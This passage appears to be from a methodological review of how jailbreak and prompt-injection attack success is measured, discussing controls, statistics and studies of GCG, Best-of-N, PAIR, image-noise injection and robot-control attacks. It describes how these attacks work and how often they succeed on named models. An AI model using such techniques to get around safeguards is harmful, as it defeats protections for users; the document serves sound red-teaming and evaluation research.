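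Resampling alone was an even more lenient control. Yang and colleagues drew ten replies to each prompt and looked at 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, replies to the edited and unedited prompts differed by more than sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14 the edit's effect was not significantly larger than a paraphrase's. The two comparisons used different statistics, and the paraphrase test is structurally more demanding, so the choice of control may not explain all 12 cases. Still, attack studies that use repeated sampling as their only baseline may credit an attack with effects that a paraphrase would also produce.

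### Testing the difference

Yang and colleagues kept each prompt's results together in all their tests. For Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler divergence, they subtracted the paraphrase's effect on each prompt from the edit's effect, then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero.

Flip rate gives one number for the whole dataset, so the comparison between the edit and the paraphrase uses a *bootstrap*. Each round draws a new set of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates both flip rates. The bootstrap ran for 10,000 rounds on MedQA and 1,000 elsewhere. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the edit did not flip more answers than the paraphrase.

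The resampling method was a *permutation test*, which pooled the ten replies to an unedited prompt with the ten replies to its edited version, divided the 20 at random into two groups of ten, and measured the difference between the groups. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how large a difference can arise by chance if the edit has no effect.

A strict comparison could miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues tested it on an edit that should change the model's answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answer changed 87% of the time on the smaller Llama model and 96% on the larger one, exceeding the rates for paraphrases by 84 and 96 percentage points. They then asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant excess, and the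 fifth showed one that was just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046).

A real directional bias also remained after the comparison. In Bias-in-Bios, the set of biographies of professors and nurses, the half-unit drop in the log-odds of "professor" appeared in both tested models. Flip rate was less reliable for detecting the bias. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, gender swaps changed the smaller model's answers only 0.3 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, which was not significant (p = 0.09), but the regression still detected the shift.

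Yang and colleagues' re-examination of DiscrimEval shows why it matters to measure direction. In this benchmark, a model recommends yes or no in decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. On the larger Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. But none of the 14 demographic changes they tested affected the output significantly more than paraphrasing did.

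That does not prove the absence of bias, because each comparison had only 70 scenarios and the tests measured the amount of change but not its direction. If paraphrases moved some scenarios one unit toward "yes" and others one unit toward "no", while changing the race moved them all one unit toward "yes", the amounts would be equal and the tests would find no difference, even though only the change of race had a consistent direction. An attack study that compared raw output change with a paraphrase control could miss steering in the same way.

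### What carries over to attacks

In the MedQA result, the auditor chose the edit in advance, so the result does not show that attacks are usually no better than paraphrases. An attacker searches for the edit with the greatest effect, so a successful attack should exceed its control by far more than 0.8 percentage points. The same design still applies to attacks. Every prompt receives both an edit and a control of matching size, and a statistical test determines whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

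For an attack with a target, researchers should compare how often each version of the prompt reaches the target, not how often the answer changes. Yang and colleagues note that a model-written paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which makes the control's effect larger and the comparison more conservative. Paraphrases of harmful requests also need checking. A paraphrase might make a request that the model refuses sound more innocent, and if the model answers for that reason, the control is in effect a mild attack.

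### Random tokens in the same positions

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a closely matched control for an attack that replaces tokens. They used a version of HotFlip to edit 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The attack picked positions in each passage at random. At each position, it used gradients to estimate which 50 replacement tokens would raise the model's *loss* (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) most. It then tried all 50 and kept the one that raised the loss most, if any did.

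For each token the attack replaced, the control put a random token from the model's vocabulary in the same position, so the two versions of a passage differed only in the replacement tokens. Output divergence is the number of single-character or single-token changes needed to turn one output into the other, divided by the length of the longer output. The results below are for GPT-2, a small, older language model.

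| Measure | Unedited | Random tokens | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 5% edit rate | 3.92 | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| Loss, 30% edit rate | 3.92 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| Output divergence, 5% edit rate | 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Output divergence, 30% edit rate | 0 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

HotFlip had a larger effect than random tokens in every row and in the other five models (three larger versions of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models), so the choice of tokens mattered. But random tokens produced 61% of HotFlip's rise in loss at the lower rate and 65% at the higher one, and 72% and 89% of its output divergence. Someone who saw only the HotFlip column might attribute damage to the optimiser that came mostly from replacing tokens at all.

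The control shows that optimised edits disrupt these models more than random ones do. None of this is evidence of steering, because the attack is designed only to raise the loss, not to produce a particular output. To test for steering, Chan and colleagues would have needed to aim the attack at a chosen continuation and count how often each version produced it.

The control also does not show why HotFlip did better. The attack tried up to 50 tokens at each position, while the control used the first random token it drew. In a separate run on GPT-2 at the 30% rate, Chan and colleagues limited the attack to one candidate per position, the token ranked highest by the gradient. The mean loss was 8.91, close to the random control's 8.52. With 100 candidates, it was 11.65. Much of the advantage may therefore come from trying many tokens, although the one-candidate attack probably also made fewer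 edits, since it rejected any that failed to raise the loss. Testing 50 random tokens at each position and keeping the most damaging one would separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of trying many tokens.

The same experiments show that whether two edits are equal in size depends on the unit. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the characters at random, GPT-2's output divergence reached 0.88, compared with 0.64 when HotFlip replaced up to 30% of the tokens. Replacing 30% of the characters corrupts nearly every word, so it is a much bigger edit than replacing 30% of the tokens.

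### Random search as a baseline

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues used a random baseline that searches in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first released in 2024). The paper is mainly about how robustness changes with model size and with the computing power spent on attack and defence. Most of their tests attacked language models that they had turned into classifiers with two possible answers, such as "spam" and "not spam".

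Howe and colleagues' baseline, RandomToken, adds ten random tokens to the end of the text. If the classifier still answers correctly, RandomToken replaces all ten and tries again, until the classifier makes a mistake or the attack runs out of rounds. The optimised attack, GCG, also used ten tokens and tested 128 candidate changes in each round. RandomToken was given many more rounds than GCG because each of its rounds takes far less computation. Howe and colleagues counted only examples that the classifier had answered correctly before the attack, since a mistake on any other example might reflect a lack of ability.

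A random baseline is especially important when there are only two labels, because the success rate alone can't distinguish steering from disruption. If the attacker wants spam to be classified as legitimate email, the only wrong answer is also the target, so any disruption that changes the answer counts as a success.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reused RandomToken to test a defence and stated the budget for each attack. GCG ran for ten rounds, each with a gradient calculation and 128 candidates, for a total of 1,280 classifier checks. RandomToken made 500 draws, with one check each. Both attacks added ten tokens and ran on 100 examples per dataset. Without any defence, the success rates were as follows:

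| Classifier and task | RandomToken | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, film reviews | 98% | 99% |
| Pythia-1.4B, film reviews | 73% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B, spam | 55% | 96% |
| Pythia-1.4B, password matching | 92% | 92% |

GCG succeeded 97% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, but blind guessing came within four percentage points of that, so GCG's rate alone is weak evidence that its optimisation helped. In the password task, the classifier must say whether two passwords are the same. Its accuracy without an attack was also 92%, so both attacks probably flipped every answer it had got right, and their success rates can't show which attack is stronger. The inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so adding ten tokens is a very large edit.

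GCG's leads over RandomToken on Pythia-1.4B are weaker evidence for guided search than they appear, because RandomToken had only 39% as many checks (500 against 1,280). Examples still unflipped after 500 random draws are on average harder, so each further 500 draws should flip at most the same share of those that remain. By this rough calculation, 1,280 draws would have raised RandomToken's rate to at most about 87% on spam and 95% on film reviews, leaving aside chance variation in 100 examples. GCG would still lead on spam, but nearly all of its 24-point lead on film reviews could come from the extra checks.

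RandomToken also can't serve as a random-edit control, because its success rate reflects up to 500 attempts per example. If a random suffix had the same chance of flipping every review, a chance of about 0.5% per draw would be enough to flip 93% of reviews within 500 draws. A typical random suffix might therefore do almost nothing. Researchers who want to know whether the content of a GCG suffix matters should report the average success rate of single random draws alongside the result of the random search.

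After He and colleagues applied their defence to the Qwen classifier, random search succeeded on 38% of film reviews, compared with 26% for GCG. They suggest that random suffixes exploited a tendency to change negative verdicts into positive ones. If so, almost any added text would push verdicts towards positive, and this would account for much of the success of an attack that turns negative verdicts positive. Reporting negative-to-positive and positive-to-negative changes separately, each with its own random baseline, would reveal this.

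### A paired example

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher has 100 requests that a model refuses. The researcher tests each request with an optimised suffix and, separately, with a random suffix of the same length. The judge counts a reply as a success only if it contains the requested content.

| | Random edit succeeds | Random edit fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimised edit succeeds** | 25 | 45 | 70 |
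| **Optimised edit fails** | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The optimised edit succeeds on 25 + 45 = 70 requests and the random edit on 25 + 5 = 30, so the attack success rates are 70% and 30% and the excess is 40 percentage points. The random edit alone succeeded on five requests, presumably by chance, and some of the 45 successes unique to the optimised edit must also be due to chance, so the optimiser can't be credited with all 45. Subtracting the five from the 45 gives the same 40.

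*McNemar's test* checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It ignores the 50 requests on which both edits had the same result, because they do not favour either edit. If the edits were equally effective, each would be expected to win about half of the other 50. The test statistic is

(45 − 5)² / (45 + 5) = 1,600 / 50 = 32

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The exact calculation treats each of the 50 requests as a fair coin toss, so a split at least as uneven as 45 to 5 would occur about four times in a billion.

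The size of the effect is more informative than the p-value. For paired results, the standard error of the excess is

√[(45 + 5) − (45 − 5)² / 100] / 100 = √34 / 100 ≈ 0.058

or 5.8 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 29 to 51 points. The researcher can be confident that the optimised edit does better, but not that the true excess is close to 40.

The optimised edit could also have reached 70% with little advantage over the random one. Suppose both edits had succeeded on 62 requests, only the optimised one on eight, only the random one on four, and neither on 26. The random edit's rate would be 66%, the excess would be four points, and the test statistic would be 1.3, which is not significant. Reporting only the 70% would not distinguish this case from the earlier one.

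A random-edit control does not make up for a loose success rule. If the judge had counted every non-refusal as a success, the 40-point difference might only mean that the optimised suffix produced gibberish more often than the random one.

### Why one random draw is not enough

The random edit's 30% success rate came from one draw per request, so another set of draws would give somewhat different results. Because each request had its own suffix, much of this variation averages out over 100 requests, but the result for any single request remains unreliable. If 30% of random suffixes work on a request, a single draw has a 70% chance of failing, which would make the request appear to need an optimised suffix. Twenty draws would estimate that 30% with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and 100 draws would reduce the error to about five.

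When a researcher tests one random suffix on every request, as the natural control for a GCG suffix meant to work on many requests, the measured excess over the control can depend heavily on which random suffix was drawn. Suppose half of all random suffixes succeed on 10% of requests and the other half on 50%. An optimised suffix with a 70% success rate exceeds the 30% average by 40 points, but comparing it with a single random suffix would give an excess near 60 points or near 20. McNemar's test would not reveal the problem, because it accounts for variation between requests but not between suffixes. Testing more random suffixes would help, whereas adding requests would still leave the variation between suffixes unmeasured.

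With many random suffixes, the researcher can also rank the optimised one among them. If it were no different from a random suffix, it would beat all K random ones with probability 1/(K + 1). Reaching the 5% level therefore takes at least 19 random suffixes, and reaching 0.1% takes at least 999. The comparison should use new requests, since the optimiser has already fitted its suffix to the old ones.

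The rarer a success is, the more random suffixes are needed to detect it. If a random suffix gets the model to comply with a request once in 200 attempts, 20 draws will miss it 90% of the time. When all 20 draws fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 draws with no successes.

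## Random edits and repeated sampling as attacks in themselves

Random edits sometimes jailbreak a model, so a random-edit control can have a substantial success rate. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured that rate in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* by treating random edits as an attack.

They tested 17 open models on 450 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, using six kinds of edit. Three added a string of random characters before, after or inside the request, and the other three replaced, inserted or deleted single characters at random places. The number of characters added, replaced or deleted was only 5% of the request's length, and they tried 25 edits of one kind on each request. In the main tests the models used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token, so only the edits could make the replies vary.

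The judge, a fine-tuned language model, can make a mistake on any of the 25 replies to each request. Vega and colleagues labelled 1,220 sets of replies by hand to see how much this mattered. Among sets with no compliant reply, the judge wrongly flagged at least one reply in 19.7% of those from character replacement, compared with 2.4% of those from unedited requests. To count an attack as successful, they therefore required at least three flagged replies for character replacement and two for deletion, but only one for random suffixes and unedited requests. For character replacement, this lowered the false positive rate to 4.9% but missed 10.2% of real successes.

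The table gives the share of requests on which each method succeeded. In the last three columns, the models sampled their replies at a *temperature* of 1, choosing each token at random according to its probability.

| Model | Unedited, one greedy reply | 25 deletion edits, greedy | Unedited, 25 sampled replies | 25 deletion edits, sampled | 25 random suffixes, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 30% | 26% | 32% | 23% |
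| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 40% | 45% | 49% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 34% | 25% | 17% |
| Phi 3 Small | 17% | 38% | 40% | 47% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 85% | 92% | 90% | 90% |

Under greedy decoding, deletions raised success by 12 to 21 percentage points, but the edited request had 25 different replies and the unedited request had only one. When both had 25 sampled replies, the advantage shrank to 4–7 points on three models and disappeared on the other two.

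The stricter rule for deletions explains part of this. If one flagged reply counts as a success in both arms, deletions lead resampling by 13 to 20 points on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3 Small, and trail it by one point on Llama 3.1. This looser rule also counts more of the judge's mistakes as successes, so the true advantage is uncertain.

The same rule applied to random suffixes and unedited requests, and the suffixes did worse than resampling on all five models. This matters for studies of GCG because a random suffix, their natural control, may itself push a model toward refusal. Vega and colleagues saw an extreme case in a version of the model Zephyr trained to resist GCG. It refused more requests, including harmless ones, as they lengthened the random suffix up to about 25 characters.

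Random edits also provide a baseline for judging designed attacks. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target model's replies. On Llama 3.1, PAIR raised success by 83 points over the unedited request, while the best kind of random edit raised it by 19. Both counted as successful if at least one reply was flagged. DeepInception, which sets the request inside a layered story, raised success by only 8 points, less than random typos did, so that gain alone doesn't show that the story works. PAIR's lead may also be somewhat inflated, since it tends to soften the request. In one example, a request for an insulting comment became a request for tactful criticism, and the judge still counted the reply as a success.

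### Success over many tries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 2% and N = 100, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, so an edit that fails 98% of the time will usually succeed at least once in 100 tries. Each try needs fresh randomness, because a model with perfectly greedy decoding gives the same reply every time it receives the same request.

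Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made many more tries in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of 159 harmful requests, trying each one until the model gave a harmful reply or they reached 10,000 tries. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies and checked every flagged reply by hand. Such checks are essential at this scale because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would produce false successes on 63% of requests after 1,000 tries, even if the model never gave a harmful reply.

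| Tries per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% | 34% | 8% |
| 100 | 49% | 41% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 63% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 78% | 50% |

A single try with the unedited prompt succeeded for 0.6% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. All these models date from 2024, so the figures can't be used to estimate success rates on current models.

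Success grew much more slowly than the formula predicts with a single value of p. If every request had the same chance, the 34% for Claude at 50 tries would imply a p of about 0.8%, and 1,000 tries would succeed on more than 99.9% of requests. The observed figure was 63%. Hughes and colleagues instead found that the results roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted for each model. Fitted to the first 1,000 tries on text requests, the curve predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

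### Why one value of p misleads

The formula overestimates success because some requests are far harder than others. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of tries needed for a single request often varied by several orders of magnitude between models and runs. The ranking of requests by difficulty was fairly consistent, with a rank correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs of models.

The table shows three invented sets of requests, all with an average success rate of 2% per try. In the first, every request has the same chance. In the second, a tenth of the requests have a 20% chance and the rest have none. In the third, the chances follow a *Beta distribution*, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, most requests are very hard and a few are easy.

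| Tries per request | All at 2% | A tenth at 20%, the rest at zero | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 27% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 42% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 54% |

One try per request would not distinguish the three sets, but the risk of allowing 100 tries differs greatly among them. Calculating overall success from the average p overestimates it whenever p varies between requests, because for more than one try, 1 − (1 − p)^N rises less and less steeply as p increases.

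Estimating p separately for each request can cause the opposite error. A request that has failed in all 1,000 tries has an observed success rate of zero, and treating that as its true rate implies that it will never succeed. Hughes and colleagues found that this assumption made their forecasts too low for the models that were easiest to jailbreak. When they gave the requests that had never succeeded a small chance of success, the forecasts improved for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but became too high for the Gemini models.

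A Beta distribution allows for hard requests without assuming that any are impossible. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries is B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. For large N, this share shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). In the example, ten times as many tries reduce the unbroken share by only about a fifth. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this distribution to predict success at 1,000 tries from 100 samples, with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

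### Whether a successful edit works again

Best-of-N succeeds partly because it samples many replies and partly because it edits the requests. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues sampled 500 replies to each unedited request. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 edited tries succeeded on 24% of requests, about three and a half times the rate for 500 unedited tries. The proportional gains on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were at least as large.

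This is a clearer advantage over resampling than Vega and colleagues found. Heavier edits may explain the difference, since Hughes and colleagues scrambled the middle letters of most longer words, while Vega and colleagues changed 5% of the characters. The two teams also used different models and requests.

An edit that succeeded once often failed when tried again. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text prompt to the same model another 100 times at temperature 1. On average, 15% of replies were harmful for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the other four models in between. They conclude that the method exploits randomness in the system rather than finding edits that work reliably.

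That conclusion may understate what some of the edits do. If all edits of a request had the same chance of success, we would expect an edit found on the 500th try to work again about once in 500 attempts. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, over three-quarters of the successes took more than 100 tries, yet the successful edits worked again 15% of the time on average. Unless a few easy requests account for that average, the search must have found some edits much better than a typical random one. At a temperature of zero, many successful edits worked either almost every time or almost never, which also suggests the particular edit matters.

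Edits that work on one request may fail on another. Hughes and colleagues tested this by applying 480 random combinations of audio changes, such as changes to speed, pitch and background noise, to recordings of spoken requests. No combination succeeded on more than 4% of requests for either of two Gemini models. Text edits may transfer differently, but an attacker who has to search again for every request has not found the kind of general-purpose suffix that GCG aims for.

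### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) examines two sources of randomness in reported success rates, the attack and the judge. A new run of a random search will find different edits, and a language model that samples its verdicts may label the same reply harmful on one reading and harmless on the next.

Their measure, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), requires the judge to return k harmful verdicts in a row. With r = 1 for a harmful verdict and r = 0 for a harmless one,

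CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

so a single harmless verdict makes the whole product zero. The ASR at k is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1, and k = 1 gives the usual ASR.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested Best-of-N, PAIR and two other attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, although their abstract mentions drops of up to 30. PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks kept the same order, so judge noise affected the reported rates more than their ranking.

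The judge's randomness caused the entire drop. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the ASR was the same at k = 10 as at k = 1. This suggests that the ten verdicts were on the same reply, because a model that generated a new reply each time would probably have refused at least once. If so, these results show how often a success depends on the judge's randomness. They don't show how often an edit would produce a harmful reply again, which the resampling by Hughes and colleagues addresses.

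Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is also a strict test. A reply the judge rates harmful 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing (0.9^10), and if enough verdicts are required, any reply on which the judge's verdict varies will eventually fail. The average verdict would show more directly how much the judge's verdicts vary. The precision of the results is unclear because Monteuuis and colleagues give the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. With 10 prompts, one changed outcome would move the rate in a single run by 10 percentage points.

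They excluded commercial models from the attacks because such tests would probably violate the providers' terms of service, and they leave open whether the findings apply to these models. They did test whether newer commercial models give identical replies at a temperature of zero, running each of 20 harmless prompts ten times. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single output from an unedited prompt is therefore a weak baseline, even at zero temperature.

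### Templates and system prompts

Text that researchers regard as part of the set-up can change success rates as much as an attack does. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, including or omitting different parts of the prompt. These parts included a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that in most cases told the model to be cautious and harmless, and a template that asked the model to begin with an agreeable phrase if it knew the answer. A judge scored the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and scores of 3 or more counted as successes.

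In the main tests, Machado and colleagues encoded the requests in Base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Removing the template changed the scores significantly on all seven models. Success fell to zero from 96% on one version of Zephyr and from 85% on one version of Mistral. Removing the system prompt changed the scores significantly on four of the six models with data. On Llama 2, for example, success rose from 22% to 31%.

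These results do not show what the template or the system prompt does to a plain request, because the encoding was present in both arms. The template is hardly neutral, since it includes a request for the kind of opening that GCG searches for, and its effect varied with the attack. When Machado and colleagues used an optimised suffix instead of encoding, removing the template raised success on another version of Zephyr from 19% to 33%.

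The Mann-Whitney significance test they used treats the two sets of replies as independent, although both came from the same requests. A paired test would have used the data better. With 520 requests, even small effects can be statistically significant, and one of the four system-prompt effects was a difference of only three points.

Without encoding, the version of Zephyr that reached 96% had a success rate of 80%, so encoding added only 16 points. On the other version, encoding lowered the success rate from 20% to 12%. An attack study should therefore use the same template and system prompt in every arm, and report how often the model complies under them when there is no attack.

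### Risk and cause

Much of the disagreement about successful random edits comes from treating risk and cause as one question. Their success can seem to prove that the model is unsafe, because an attacker needs only one harmful answer, whether from a clever edit or a lucky one. It can also seem to settle the question of cause, by proving that the content of an edit doesn't matter and so that no steering took place.

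Risk is the chance that an attacker gets what they want within the tries, time and money they have. Measuring it does not require subtracting the success rate of a random control, because attackers can use random edits too. Hughes and colleagues made 100 tries per request on GPT-4o, at a cost of about $9, and got harmful replies to about half the requests. They counted replies with relevant but incomplete information as harmful, so the share of requests that would fully serve an attacker may be smaller.

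The success rate per try is the best evidence of whether an edit steered the model, because repeated tries hide the difference between the edit and its control. Suppose an optimised suffix succeeds 70% of the time and a random one 2% of the time on each try, whatever the request. With one try each, the gap is 68 percentage points. With 100 tries each, the optimised suffix is almost certain to succeed at least once and the random one has an 87% chance, so the gap shrinks to 13 points although neither suffix has changed.

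Random edits as a group can't show steering, because they are the control. But some individual edits that Hughes and colleagues found would probably keep beating other random edits on the request they were found for, and those would count as steering.

A low success rate poses more risk when the attacker can choose among the replies. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot can discard 99 refusals and keep the one answer. The seed seller can't do that, because each visitor to the gardening website sees only one reply. If an edit makes the model recommend leeks 2% of the time, about two in 100 visitors will see that recommendation, and the 87% chance that at least one will see it is of little use to the seller. Similarly, an attacker who puts a prompt injection in an email gets only one attempt if the agent reads the email once.

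Why an attack succeeds also affects which defences will work. Limiting the number of tries would make random search much less effective. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stopping at 50 tries instead of 10,000 would have cut the success rate from 78% to 34%. The same limit would barely affect an edit that works 70% of the time.

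## Experiments that score disruption and target delivery separately

Researchers can score every attempt twice to find out how often an attack disrupts the output without delivering the target. One score records whether the output changed or the original task failed, and the other records whether the target appeared. Three experiments from 2026 did this and got very different results. In one, the attack changed two-thirds of the replies but produced some trace of the target in fewer than 1% of them. In another, nearly every edit that made a robot fail its task also made it do the attacker's task.

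Two of the three experiments altered images and one altered text. Their designs also apply to prompt edits, but the success rates may be different.

### Altered photos that rarely delivered the phrase

Liu and Lao studied an attacker who alters a photo before a user uploads it to a chatbot. The user asks an ordinary question, such as what the photo shows, and the attacker wants the reply to contain a chosen phrase. The seven target phrases included a web address, an advertising slogan, a false claim about an election and a request for the user's card number.

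They made each altered photo in two stages. First, they optimised an abstract image to push several models toward the phrase, regardless of which of 60 questions accompanied it. A second, ready-made model then converted that image into faint noise, which they added to an ordinary photo. No pixel changed by more than 16/255 of its range.

The experiment combined the seven phrases with seven photos and 15 questions, and used noise optimised against two, three or four small open models. Each model answered every question about both the original and the altered photo, which gave 6,615 pairs of replies. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated each pair on two four-level scales, one for how much the answer changed and one for how much target content appeared.

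| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reply changed, by string similarity | About 4,390 | 66.4% |
| Reply changed substantially or completely, by the judge | About 3,080 | 46.6% |
| Any target content, including loosely related fragments | 50 | 0.756% |
| The phrase or something close in meaning | 19 | 0.287% |
| The phrase word for word, or nearly so | 2 | 0.030% |

Liu and Lao describe the gap between disruption and delivery as roughly 90-fold. This fits the string measure, since 66.4% divided by 0.756% is 88. In one passage they derive the same gap from the judge's 46.6%, but that figure gives a ratio of only 62. The smaller ratio is fairer because string similarity counts mere rewording as a change. Elsewhere they give a delivery rate of about 0.2% for the exact phrase, which does not match the two cases in their tables.

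The overall disruption rate combines models that behaved in opposite ways. Three of them gave a different reply to 99.5% of the altered photos, while the fourth, BLIP-2, never changed its reply in 2,205 pairs. Liu and Lao report that BLIP-2 repeats the user's question instead of describing the photo, with or without the noise, so its unchanged replies are not evidence of robustness. They nonetheless suggest that its design may filter out the noise and could inspire a defence.

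Excluding BLIP-2 raises the judge's disruption rate to 70% and the rate for any target content to 1.1%. Their ratio stays at 62 because BLIP-2 added no cases to either count.

BLIP-2 also accounts for an apparent trend in disruption, which rose from 50.0% to 66.2% and then 74.7% as Liu and Lao optimised the noise against two, three and four models. They attribute the rise to the additional models. However, each rate covers only the models used to make that batch of photos, so BLIP-2 supplied half of the replies in the first batch, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. If BLIP-2's replies never changed and the other models' replies always did, the rates would be 50%, 67% and 75% without the extra models making the noise any more disruptive.

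Disruption, measured by string similarity, was almost identical for all seven phrases, ranging from 66.2% to 66.5%. Delivery varied much more. Related content appeared in 15 of the 945 replies for the web address, but in none of the 945 for a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. The disruption rate therefore did not predict which phrases would produce related content in the replies.

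Liu and Lao expected screenshots and scanned documents to be easier to exploit than ordinary photos, because replies about them already contain details like web addresses and account information. They conclude that the results confirm this. A scanned bill and a screenshot of code did have the highest delivery rates, but a chat screenshot had no deliveries. Across all four screenshots and documents, the delivery rate for any target content was 0.77%, compared with 0.74% for the three ordinary photos. The explanation may still hold for the clearer cases. Among the ten examples Liu and Lao selected for closer study, every delivery of the phrase or something close to it came from a screenshot or document.

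### What random noise might have produced

Liu and Lao did not test photos with random noise of the same strength. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the changed replies, but any noise that degraded the photos might also have changed the replies.

The missing comparison also makes the delivery figures harder to interpret. Of the 50 replies with target content, 31 contained only loosely related fragments. When the target was the false election claim, for example, some replies described a photo as a collage of text containing words such as "PRESIDENT". A model that misreads noise as text may output many different words, and a few will fit the attacker's theme by chance. When the target was the request for a card number, one model's description of a shipping bill included made-up account and bank details. Random noise that blurred the bill might have caused the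 same error.

Even the two closest matches are open to doubt. In both, the target was www.example.com, a standard placeholder that a model might well produce when making up a web address. An address that appears nowhere else would have been a better target. In the case Liu and Lao describe in detail, the user asked the model to copy the text from the code screenshot. The model described what looked like a web browser and gave the address instead of the code, so the reply contained the target but was also badly disrupted.

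Liu and Lao scored each reply only against its own target, but they released all the replies, so researchers could partly check these results without running the models again. Each photo exists in versions made for all seven phrases, so a judge could look for the web address in replies to the versions made for the other six. If the address appeared just as often in those replies, the choice of target would not explain its appearance.

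When successes are this rare, a few mistakes by the judge can change the rate considerably. Liu and Lao compared DeepSeek's ratings with those of another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which they describe as a human labeller. The two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on target content. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) DeepSeek reported target content only where Claude did, and it missed some weaker cases that Claude reported. Liu and Lao conclude that their delivery rates are, if anything, too low.

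The sample is too small to support that conclusion. It had roughly 100 pairs without target content, and finding no false positives among them is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 3%, about four times the entire 0.756%. People could resolve the question by reading all 50 flagged replies.

Liu and Lao also argue that the 60–80% success rates reported for similar image attacks combine disruption with delivery. Their experiment shows how far the two can differ, but not how much of the published rates is disruption, because they tested a new two-stage attack and did not rescore replies from the earlier studies.

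### Noise, an untargeted attack and a targeted attack

Dai and colleagues compared their attack with random noise. They attacked eight *world action models*, which control robots and are trained to predict future camera images and the robot's next actions. For each model, they optimised one pattern of pixel changes, none larger than 4/255, and added it to every camera image in every task. The pattern was meant to push one component of the robot's movement to its highest value.

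They also tested BadWAM, an existing untargeted attack designed to push the robot's actions away from the clean ones in any direction. They limited it to the same maximum pixel change. The results below are for the model FastWAM on two sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The target shift is a percentage of half the component's range.

| Condition | LIBERO-Long: tasks completed | LIBERO-Long: target shift | LIBERO-Goal: tasks completed | LIBERO-Goal: target shift |
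|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | −0.1 | 96% | −0.2 |
| Random noise | 52% | −0.7 | 81% | 1.1 |
| BadWAM | 57% | −1.2 | 85% | 1.0 |
| Targeted attack | 0% | 58.0 | 0% | 90.9 |

On LIBERO-Long, random noise cut task completion from 94% to 52% but did not move the robot toward the target. An attack success rate that counted every failed task would give noise a score of 48%. The target shift shows that the targeted attack had a different kind of effect from noise, whereas task completion alone would make it look like stronger noise.

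The pattern was similar on RoboTwin, another set of simulated tasks. Noise and BadWAM left completion at 84–94% across seven models and shifted the movement by at most 0.2. The targeted attack reduced completion to 0–2% and shifted the movement by 29 to 85.

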